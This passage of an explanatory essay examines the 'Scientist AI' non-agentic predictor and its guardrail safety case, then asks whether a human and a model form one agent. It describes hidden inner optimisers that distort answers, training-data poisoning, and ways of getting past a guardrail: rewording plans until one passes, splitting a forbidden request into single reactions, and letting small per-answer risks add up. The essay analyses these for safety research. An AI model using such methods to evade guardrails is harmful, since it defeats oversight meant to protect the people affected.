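Ignorance can also be the shared cause of many errors. A network that gives the same probability for everything gives the same estimate of harm whether a chatbot's reply is released or withheld. If the scaffold applied the comparative rule above to those replies, with any threshold above zero, it would approve all 10,000 harmful ones. Such networks may be common before training, since designers can deliberately start them with estimates near 50%. An absolute limit on risk would solve this particular problem, because the scaffold would block everything if the network put every harm at 50%. But errors can be correlated without any goal causing them, so somebody has to check the rarity claim for each use.

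Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts the limit on C_bad, and they call the smallness of R_shell a conjecture that nobody has yet established for specific scenarios. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones. Finding a lot of them would refute a small R_shell, but finding none would not confirm it. The argument also requires enough data for the ideal posterior to identify the relevant hazards. If the data contain nothing about a certain kind of harm, even a perfect approximation to the posterior would offer little protection against it.

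### Could a goal-seeking part arise anyway?

Even if training never rewards a goal, a network might develop an *inner optimiser*, a component that searches for outputs that serve a goal of its own, because the same machinery happens to help with prediction. Such a network could answer accurately almost everywhere and distort its answers only where that served the goal.

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their reply does not depend on where the errors come from. An inner optimiser that brings about H has to make the guardrail underrate harm repeatedly. It therefore belongs to the same small set as every other dangerous predictor, so the bound already covers it. Training does not reward its distortions, and penalises them because they move the predictor further from the ideal posterior. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long deception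 harder to sustain.

The system's explanations also make it harder for a hidden goal to distort its estimates. To improve an estimate, the system can write out the intermediate statements on which the estimate depends and assign a probability to each. If a goal appears in this reasoning, people can inspect it. If the goal is left out, the distorted conclusion will be inconsistent with the stated steps, and the objective penalises that inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that the prior penalises theories of the world that contain a hidden agenda. It halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description, so an agenda that takes ten bits to describe reduces the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024.

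This reply moves the problem into C_bad without settling it. If networks with inner optimisers are better predictors, training for accuracy will favour them even without a signal about consequences. Comparing networks within a loss band removes part of that advantage, since all of them are about equally accurate, but training might still reach a given accuracy more easily through networks with inner optimisers. The paper allows for accidental links of this kind and suggests testing whether gradients and other quantities available during training can predict which networks are dangerous. It also concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal.

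### Progress and criticism so far

The published case is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm, and they do not test whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as ordinary language models. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had so far tried its methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular domains.

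At the 2025 talk, one listener asked where the system would get the knowledge of human values it needs to judge what an agent may do. Bengio answered that people would have to define the red lines, preferably through democratic choice. Another warned that attackers who understood how the training data was labelled could poison it. Bengio replied that the system would treat doubtful text only as a claim that somebody had made. When someone asked which part might prove hardest, he said that a statement's meaning inside the system might drift away from its ordinary meaning. An operator who asked whether a drug was "safe" might then get an honest answer based on a different meaning of the word.

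### What the guarantee leaves out

The safety argument covers harm that arises from goals hidden in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues list a good deal that it does not cover:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power
- hostile queries that aim to trick the system
- a prior or dataset that somebody has engineered to steer the predictor's users
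- agents built on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact

The last exclusion matters even to a single operator, who might use one copy to plan and another to check the plan. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and the authors leave this question to future work.

Their abstract adds that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". A scaffold may call an untrusted agent as well as the guardrail, and they accept that the resulting system can be agentic even if Q is not. They answer the objection that useful AI has to act by proposing to put the agency in audited scaffold code or "external human processes", and an operator with a plan is one such process.

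LawZero's press release for the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes misuse and larger agentic systems, and describes agentic extensions as current research. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### What an operator who plans can rely on

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explained how a user could turn the predictor into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and using the answers in the rest of a planning loop. They warned that asking for plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because selecting the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

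An operator can get the same result without asking for a plan. A landlord who wants the tenants of a building to leave could think of 100 measures, from a cash offer to cutting off the heating in winter, and ask the predictor how likely each one is to get most of the tenants out within six months. The landlord could then carry out the measure with the highest probability, report what happened and ask again. Each query is a factual question with a true or false answer. Together, the landlord and the predictor complete the planning loop, although the predictor only makes forecasts.

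If the design works, the landlord gets forecasts that aren't biased by anyone's interests, including any the predictor might have. A charity trying to keep the tenants in their homes would get the same. This lack of bias is the best argument for the approach, since an adviser without motives is better than one whose motives nobody can check. But an accurate forecast makes a plan more effective whatever the plan is for. Within the system, the tenants' protection comes from the guardrail, which works only if the designers' definition of H includes what the landlord is about to do.

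Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two restrictions for public use. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction would stop the landlord, whose questions are all about what tenants will do. It would also stop a hospital from asking whether patients will take their medicine. One example they give of a forbidden query is what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A user could instead ask about the chemistry one reaction at a time, and only the filter for harmful answers could block those questions.

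That filter judges one release at a time, although its context may include earlier queries. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1, and the effects add up. The odds of H then rise about 148-fold, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to nearly 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Even for a perfect predictor, their safety argument depends on a separate assumption that the whole series of releases stays within the limit.

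Planning also changes which errors matter. The accuracy argument is about making confident mistakes rare on the queries people actually ask. But an operator who compares many plans and picks the best also unintentionally selects for plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose that each of the landlord's 100 measures has a true 30% chance of success, and that the predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will then be about 43% on average. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the same effect in automated planning, where optimisation finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

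Estimates of harm have the same weakness. An operator who rewrites a plan until some version passes the guardrail is searching for the predictor's errors, and a long enough search can find errors that fit together. According to the rarity argument, a predictor would almost never have such a pattern of errors by chance, but here the operator's choices produce the pattern. Even an operator with no malicious intent, who keeps rewording a plan because they believe the guardrail is too strict, would be doing the same search.

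Scientist AI's designers recommend it for one kind of planning, the choice of experiments. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues outlined in 2025, the system proposes experiments that should reduce uncertainty, a guardrail screens out dangerous ones, people carry out the rest, and the results inform the next round. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and "no channel through which a user could instill one". The scientists in this cycle would not need to instill that drive, because they already want the answer and can run the experiments themselves.

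## The view that the human and the model form one agent

A group of scientists who want an answer, and a predictor that can forecast which experiment would supply it, have between them everything an agent needs. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the whole arrangement is the agent, and that it is a mistake to look for the agent in one of the parts. The idea is older than language models and comes from studies of ships' crews, notebooks and committees. It covers three claims that people often run together:

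- *The pair thinks as one.* Some of the thinking takes place in the pair as a whole, and not only in the person.
- *The pair has a goal as one.* The pair is a goal-directed agent, even if the model alone is not.
- *The pair is responsible as one.* When the pair causes harm, the blame or the legal liability belongs to the pair.

A group may act as one, think as one or be responsible as one, and none of these follows from the others. An ant colony finds food as one, but nobody blames it for taking food from a kitchen. Business partners can be jointly liable for a debt that only one of them knew about, even if they never thought or planned anything together.

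### A ship's position that nobody works out alone

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), studied navigation on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew has to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle:

1. One member of the team announces the moment over the intercom.
2. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows the compass bearing.
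3. They report the bearings to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship lies inside the small triangle where the three lines cross.
5. Another sailor measures and records the depth of the water.

Up to ten people take part. The senior ones may understand every job, but nobody is aware of the whole process at any one moment. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins's remark that each step is trivial for the person who does it, and that the steps compute the position only because they come in the right order.

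Hutchins also describes how a navigator finds the ship's speed. The navigator spans the distance between two fixes with a pair of dividers, holds the dividers against a scale marked in yards, reads 1,500 and drops the last two zeros. The speed is 15 knots. This works because the fixes are three minutes apart, an hour contains twenty such intervals, and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards:

1,500 × 20 / 2,000 = 15.

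According to Hutchins, nearly all navigators can use the rule but few know why it works. The calculation is built into the scale and the timing of the fixes, so a test of the navigator's arithmetic would not explain how the navigator arrives at the correct figure for the ship's speed.

Hutchins concludes that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of their members, because so much depends on how the work is organised. Organisation can also make a group worse. In his computer simulations of communities of simple neural networks, more communication was not always better. The same probably holds for a person and a model. An operator who reads the model's estimate before writing down their own may adopt it, and then has no second opinion to compare it with.

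The ship's computation is easier to observe than the pair's, which matters for safety. The sailors speak, write or draw every intermediate result, so an observer can follow the computation from the landmark to the chart. When an operator consults a model, the longest step takes place inside the model, where the operator cannot read it. This is no objection to treating the pair as one system, since Hutchins made no special assumptions about what went on inside his sailors' heads. But someone who studies the pair as he studied the ship will see the prompts and the answers and little of what connects them.

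### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers start with a single person instead of a team. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape in the mind takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about three tenths of a second, including the time to select the button, and players often press it just to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant in the brain did the rotating, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their *parity principle* holds that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

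Their best-known example extends the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes to 53rd Street too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had a physically identical twin whose notebook wrongly placed the museum on 51st Street, the twin would go there instead. The simplest explanation is that the twins have different beliefs.

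Both accounts suggest that the pair forms a single thinking system, but they draw its boundary differently. As Blomberg points out, Clark's version stays centred on one living organism, so Otto's mind grows to include the notebook. Hutchins's navigation team has no such centre. In Clark's version, an operator who works closely with a model is still the agent, with a larger mind than before. Anybody who believes that only the human steers could accept this. Hutchins's version conflicts with that belief because it makes the operator one component of a larger system.

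### A model consulted every day

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* explains that the standard for each is ordinary, imperfect memory. Suppose the owner of a small business asks a chatbot about tax, staffing and prices every working day.

Otto meets the condition of constant use because he rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant. The owner may meet this condition for tax but not for staffing, where she goes by instinct. Any extension of her mind would therefore hold for some topics and not others.

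*Easy availability.* The owner's phone is as easy to reach as a notebook, and occasional gaps in access don't disqualify it, since Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps either. New Scientist reports that Clark worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI become vulnerable if the service stops. Another problem is that the company behind the chatbot can replace the model overnight, and a single change to a popular model could reach millions of people. On Clark and Chalmers' account, if somebody rewrote Otto's notebook while he slept, he might wake up with new beliefs, though they leave such cases of tampering open. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny raised sabotage as an objection, though he later softened it.

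Otto meets the condition of automatic endorsement because he doesn't question whether his notebook is right. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports that Clark doubts Google can be part of a person's mind, because people judge its results critically. By the same reasoning, the model stays outside the owner's mind if she checks every tax answer against the official guidance, but may become part of it if she stops checking. The pairs that best meet the condition are therefore those in which the human oversees the model least, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that an extended mind keeps the human in control.

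Otto meets the condition of past endorsement because he wrote the notebook entries himself and accepted them at the time. Most of what a model prints is new to its user, so the user can't have endorsed it before. But Clark and Chalmers were unsure that this condition was necessary, and it fits a store of facts better than a process, since nobody approves the result of a mental rotation in advance. A chatbot is more like the button that rotates pieces in Tetris than like the notebook, except when it draws on its user's saved notes. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized" AI, which would make chatbots more like Otto's notebook.

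In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, unless a person was unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. They were more open to the idea that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs. The chatbot seems closest to the accountant. But an accountant who holds some of a client's beliefs still has their own plans, so sharing beliefs in this way does not make the two people one agent.

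It also matters who starts the exchange. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy by connecting a GPT model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether the store was to the model what the notebook is to Otto. One problem was that the model already contained a good deal of information about Clark's work without the store. Another was that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas a separate app ran the searches and supplied the model with the passages. They concluded that Digital Andy did not qualify as an extended system. A person who consults a model usually starts the exchange, as Otto does, so this test puts the operator at the centre of the combined system. The test applies differently when a scaffold decides when to call the model and when to interrupt the human, because then neither the human nor the model starts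 the exchange.

### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. The heart pumps blood through the kidneys, and the kidneys adjust how much fluid the heart has to pump, but this two-way influence does not make a kidney part of the heart. They argue that thinking has features of its own. One is that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while ink and pixels mean something only because people use them as signs. Blomberg reports that they also claim that, as a matter of fact, processes with these features happen only in brains. They would call the ship's bridge a case of naturally occurring computation rather than cognition.

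Robert Rupert, another critic, offers a more modest theory that covers the same evidence. He argues that thinking takes place in the head but depends heavily, and often surprisingly, on things outside it. On this theory, Otto has an ordinary belief that the address is in his notebook, and he looks it up there.

Clark and Chalmers replied that this description of Otto adds a needless step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. This is a good reply for a notebook that Otto never questions, but it is weaker for a chatbot. If the business owner asked about raising her prices, doubted the answer, asked again and then raised them by half the suggested amount, an explanation that left out her exchange with the chatbot would miss most of what happened.

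*Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* describes a second wave of defenders who replaced parity with integration and complementarity. On their view, an outside resource need not resemble anything in the head as long as it works closely with the brain. This suits language models, whose strengths differ from those of human memory, but it makes the boundary of the thinking system harder to find. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, writes that the theory still lacks a robust way to tell the real components of thinking from background conditions.

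One candidate test, known as mutual manipulability, counts something as a component if changing it changes the process and changing the process changes it. The electricity supply fails this test because cutting it would stop Paul Conyngham from planning his dog's vaccine, but a different plan would hardly affect the supply. The model passes. The laboratory that sequenced the dog's tumour also passes, although few people would say it was part of his mind. Different results would have changed his plan, and a different plan would have changed the laboratory's work.

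O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis, argues that the appeal to meaning cannot settle whether outside things are part of thinking or only enable it, and that the debate has stagnated as a result. Whether the human and the model together have a goal does not depend on the answer. The heart and kidneys together keep blood pressure within a narrow range, which neither could do alone, even though a kidney is not part of the heart. Adams and Aizawa's objection, if it succeeds, refutes the claim that the pair thinks as one, but not the claim that the pair has a goal.

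### Whether agency stays with the people

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepted that cognition can be distributed but denied that knowledge can be. As Blomberg explains, Giere counts the navigation team and its instruments as a cognitive system because together they produce knowledge of the ship's position. But he locates that knowledge in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others, and he would not say that the system believes or remembers anything. Similarly, an operator and a model could produce a plan together while only the operator wanted it to succeed.

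This position has the advantage of simplicity. If everything a team does follows from what its members think and how they communicate, then calling the team itself an agent adds nothing to the explanation. Blomberg replies that some systems may compute with representations that no member holds as a thought. An explanation in terms of the members' thoughts would then be incomplete, and treating the system as a kind of agent might have some benefit.

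When a model does computation that its operator never sees, the operator's thoughts don't fully explain what the pair does, but this doesn't give the pair a goal. The model's recommendation may depend on hundreds of considerations that affect the plan even if nobody thinks of them. This makes a person with a model a better example of unseen computation than the ship, where somebody reads or writes every bearing. But a driver with a satellite navigator also relies on unseen computation, and hardly anybody thinks that using one creates a new agent.

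### When a group has a view of its own

In their 2011 book on group agency, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what else a group would need. An agent, in their account, represents how things are and how it wants them to be, and can act on those representations to bring about what it wants. A group therefore needs a procedure that turns its members' opinions into a set of views consistent enough to act on. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, can fail to do this even when each member's views are consistent, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*.

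Suppose three trustees of a housing charity are deciding whether to buy a building. They agree that the charity should buy it if and only if it is structurally sound and the charity can afford it.

| | Is it sound? | Can the charity afford it? | Should the charity buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

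The charity holds, by majority vote, that the building is sound, that it can afford the building, that it should buy any sound building it can afford, and that it should not buy this one. It can't act on all four judgments. If it votes only on soundness and affordability and lets the decision follow, it buys a building that two of its three trustees think it should not buy. If it votes only on the purchase, it declines without an agreed reason.

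List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give all members equal influence, decide each question by the same rule from the members' answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. A group that wants consistent views has to give up one of the other requirements. Most often it stops deciding each question separately, so its view on a question may differ from that of most of its members. They take this as evidence that a group can, in a modest sense, have a mind of its own, and that this requires nothing mysterious.

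The table would look the same if Chloe were a predictor, because it records only her answers, and a system with no goals can supply those. A charity that let a model cast the third vote would face the same dilemma and could escape it in the same ways.

When the pair consists of one person and one model, whether its view can differ from the person's depends on how the person handles disagreements with the model's output. Suppose Ben thinks the building is sound but too expensive, and he consults a model whose output is that the charity can afford it. If he rejects the output, or is persuaded by it, the pair's view is the same as his. But if he promised beforehand to follow the model's output on questions of cost, the pair buys the building even though he still thinks it is too expensive.

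Only under the last arrangement does the pair have a view that differs from the operator's. The experimenter in the trading diary had made almost the same promise, and could have made a trade despite thinking it foolish. On List and Pettit's account, group agency therefore depends on a commitment that an operator who uses a chatbot only for suggestions has not made.

### Functional agency

Some AI researchers set the standard lower and say nothing about beliefs. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

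1. *Action generation*: it can use information from its environment to produce actions that move it towards some objective.
2. *Outcome model*: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. *Adaptation*: when that relation changes, it can change its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and they rate several familiar systems:

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
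|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the present temperature | None | None |
| Language model | Responds to the context of the session | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the context without changing its parameters |
| Human | Acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs | Can imagine what would have happened otherwise | Can reflect on its own way of learning and change it |

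The thermostat does not qualify. A language model has a little functional agency on its own, so "non-agentic" on this scale means low agency rather than none. The rating dates from early 2025 and fits today's models less well because many of them act, observe the result and try again.

A pair does not automatically get the higher of its two members' ratings, because the human's imagination contributes only if the human uses it. In the trading experiment, the outcome model that guided the trades came largely from ChatGPT.

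The landlord wants the tenants out and asks a predictor which measure is most likely to work. With the predictor's help, the landlord meets all three conditions. Suppose a new law lets tenants withhold rent whenever the heating fails. The predictor now rates cutting off the heating as less likely to work, and the landlord switches to a cash offer. Without the predictor, the landlord might not have noticed that the old plan had stopped working, and the predictor alone would only have revised its estimate. Together they meet the third condition, because they change the means and keep the end. Formal tests of agency make this kind of check precise, though their results can depend on how an observer divides up the system.

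Miehling and colleagues stress that functional agency is autonomy over the means of reaching a goal, so a system can have it even if all its goals come from somebody else. The human and the model can therefore form a functional agent even if all its aims come from the operator, which removes much of the apparent conflict with the view that the human is the only source of aims.

Others think a definition of agency must consider where a system's goals come from. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) warn that if every system with a preferred state counts as an agent, the word no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates for itself from functions that a user imposes on it. They tie agency to the way living things maintain the processes that keep them going. By this standard, the landlord is an agent but the pair is not, because the pair does nothing to keep itself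 in existence. This restriction is useful to a biologist explaining how a cell differs from a candle. It matters less to the tenants, who need to know whether the pair will produce another plan if one is blocked.

### Oracles and the people who follow them

A simpler argument for treating the pair as one agent does not depend on any theory of minds. When people carry out the plans an oracle suggests, they and the oracle together reliably bring about outcomes, which the oracle does not do alone. Most of the worry about goal-directed AI is about this ability. Businesses pay for reliable results, so commercial pressure will favour such combinations, whether the oracle or the people direct the outcomes.

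How goal-directed the combination is depends heavily on the people. Suppose that a town can reduce flooding by raising its embankment, which works in 80% of years, or by clearing its drains, which works in 40%. Then the river changes course and the two figures swap. An oracle notices at once and recommends the drains. If the town always follows the oracle, its success rate stays at 80%. If it ignores the oracle and sticks with the embankment, the rate falls to 40%. If it follows the oracle 60% of the time and otherwise sticks with the embankment, the rate is

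0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

The oracle is the same in all three cases. A test of its answers could not reveal which of these towns it belonged to.

The oracle also takes over part of the adapting, because its recommendation changes when the river moves. A manual on flood defences stays the same, so somebody has to work out that it no longer applies. This difference answers the objection that the argument would also apply to townspeople who act on what they read in books, though nobody calls a town and its library a goal-directed agent.

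The argument also doesn't establish whose goal the combination pursues. Obeying the oracle makes the combination more effective, but it pursues the people's goal only if they control what the oracle contributes. If the oracle had a hidden preference for expensive construction, a town that always obeyed it would be just as goal-directed, but toward building expensive projects.

### Goals that neither part holds

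The remaining possibility is that a combination acquires an aim nobody gave it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this *emergent agency* and define it as the appearance of qualitatively different goals or capabilities when innocuous independent systems or behaviours combine. They mainly discuss groups of AI agents, but their definition does not require every member to be an AI agent.

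Emergent capabilities are common in human-AI pairs. Conyngham could not design a cancer vaccine and the chatbot could not commission one, but together they got the work started. Emergent goals are harder to establish, though Loom's users raised the possibility and there is a plausible way for them to arise. *Generative midtended cognition (2024)* uses writing and drawing as examples of a hybrid process that lies between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool. When a model suggests a sentence while a writer is still deciding what to say, the suggestion can become part of what the writer meant to say. Over a long project, the aim itself could change in this way without either the writer or the model choosing the new one.

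A changed aim still has to pass the ordinary test for a goal. Suppose the founder of a failing company asks a chatbot every week whether to continue, but describes only the good news, so the chatbot is encouraging and the company carries on for another year. The pair seems to have the goal of keeping the company alive, which the founder would reject given all the facts. But if the founder forgets to ask one week and the company closes, the pair had only a habit. The case for a goal is much stronger if the pair finds new investors each time the old ones leave and drops every plan that would end in closure.

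Hammond and colleagues leave both the search for examples of emergent goals and the theory of them to future work, so it is too early to say how often such goals arise. They also warn that groups may develop dangerous goals that nobody can ascribe to an individual member. For a human-model pair, this would be the only case in which a complete account of the operator's intentions and an evaluation that found nothing wrong with the model would still miss the pair's goal.

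### Who answers for what the pair does

The claim about responsibility is the weakest of the three. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to bear responsibility only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions through its officers and procedures, and it has a name, money and a legal existence that outlasts any employee. The landlord and the predictor share no name, money or legal existence. Anyone who wanted an explanation from the pair would have to ask the landlord, and any compensation would come from the landlord. The landlord also meets all three conditions without the predictor, so blaming the pair would only make the landlord's part in the eviction harder to see.

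People can shift responsibility through their choice of words without noticing. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* distinguishes three research traditions. In cybernetics, a machine extends a person's agency. In work on distributed cognition, agency emerges from the whole arrangement of people and tools. In research on hybrid intelligence, designers set the balance of agency for each task. Each tradition carries unstated assumptions about liability. An accident report that describes a nurse and a dosing model as a single distributed system begins to excuse the nurse, the hospital or the developer, possibly before anyone has examined what each of them did.

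Cases are harder when the operator has control but cannot judge the options, as with a DNA sequence that no human can check by inspection. The operator can still be responsible for deciding to rely on the model. But if a regulator approved the model, the hospital recommended it and it was almost always right, that decision may have been reasonable, and then nobody seems to be at fault for the harm. Hammond and colleagues list this spreading of accountability among the ethical problems of systems with many agents.

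In a 2021 article on group agency and artificial intelligence, List compared AI systems with corporations, since both are non-human agents that can affect the world. He suggested that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have built it to function as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to accept liability. The second option is easy to apply to an operator and a model. A hospital could accept liability in advance for what its doctors decide with a diagnostic model, without taking a position on whether a doctor and a model are one agent.

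## Formal tests of agency, and why the boundary matters

A hospital can settle who is liable without deciding what the agent is, but predicting how a human-AI pair will react when circumstances change requires knowing what is pursuing the goal. Researchers have proposed formal tests for this, two of which build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can use the laws of physics, or assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The third way, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that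 the computer wants to win. On Dennett's view, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

This leaves open what to treat as the system. An observer could take the intentional stance towards the operator, the model or the pair, and the tests give different results for each.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

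Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 90% and on the left with probability 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left.

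A further experiment can show whether the mouse cares about its position itself or only about the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that only wanted cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm from experiments of this kind. It changes one *mechanism* (a rule for how one thing depends on others) at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records what responds. They proved that the algorithm correctly identifies the decision-makers and what each one wants, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter any mechanism.

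The answer can also depend on how much of a system's history the observer includes. A thermostat will not adapt if somebody converts its heater into a cooler, so by itself it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally fails once training has stopped, while the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

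Similarly, a frozen predictor fails the test, but a training process that rewards accuracy would produce different predictions if the facts changed, so it counts as an agent with accuracy as its goal. The process would adapt to what people do with the predictions only if those effects fed back into training, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

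MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, stay closer to Dennett's wording. They measure how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising some utility function U predicts what it does. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take each average level of U that a decision-maker could achieve, from the worst possible to the best, and find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions, and they assume nothing about the decision-maker beyond the goal and a level of competence.
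2. Find the prediction that fits the actual behaviour best.
3. Subtract the score for guessing at random among the n options.

In symbols, if p(D) is the probability that a prediction gives to the option actually chosen, given what the decision-maker could see, then

MEG = max E[ln p(D) − ln(1/n)],

where the maximum is over the predictions from step 1 and the result is in nats. Each prediction gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β stands for competence. At zero the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain.

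Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives each side 50% and scores ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two options.

MEG is never negative, is zero whenever the decision cannot affect U, and does not change when U is rescaled. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

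The MEG score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for goals of different sizes. MEG was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. More policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming at it.

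The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires somebody to change how the world works, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness in behaviour under existing conditions. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's algorithm can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller labels certain variables as mechanisms. They concede that MEG's main drawback is that a score may not hold when conditions change.

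### An actor and a critic

Both tests become harder to apply when a system has several parts. The best-studied example is *actor-critic* learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, whose simplest form is much like an operator who follows a predictor's advice. The critic's only objective is to estimate accurately the reward that each possible action would bring. The actor's only objective is to choose an action that gets a high estimate from the critic. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the actual reward, but neither part has that reward as its objective.

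Suppose that the actor chooses headlines for a website and the reward is a click. Readers click 30% of the time when they are calm and 80% of the time when they are anxious. A mild headline makes 20% of them anxious and an alarming one makes 70% anxious. An accurate critic therefore gives these estimates:

- mild headline: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%
- alarming headline: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 65%

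The actor chooses the alarming headline. If readers later get used to alarming headlines and only 10% of them become anxious, the second estimate drops to 35% and the actor switches to the mild headline. So the system chooses headlines for their effect on readers' anxiety, although neither part has the objective of making readers anxious, or even of getting clicks.

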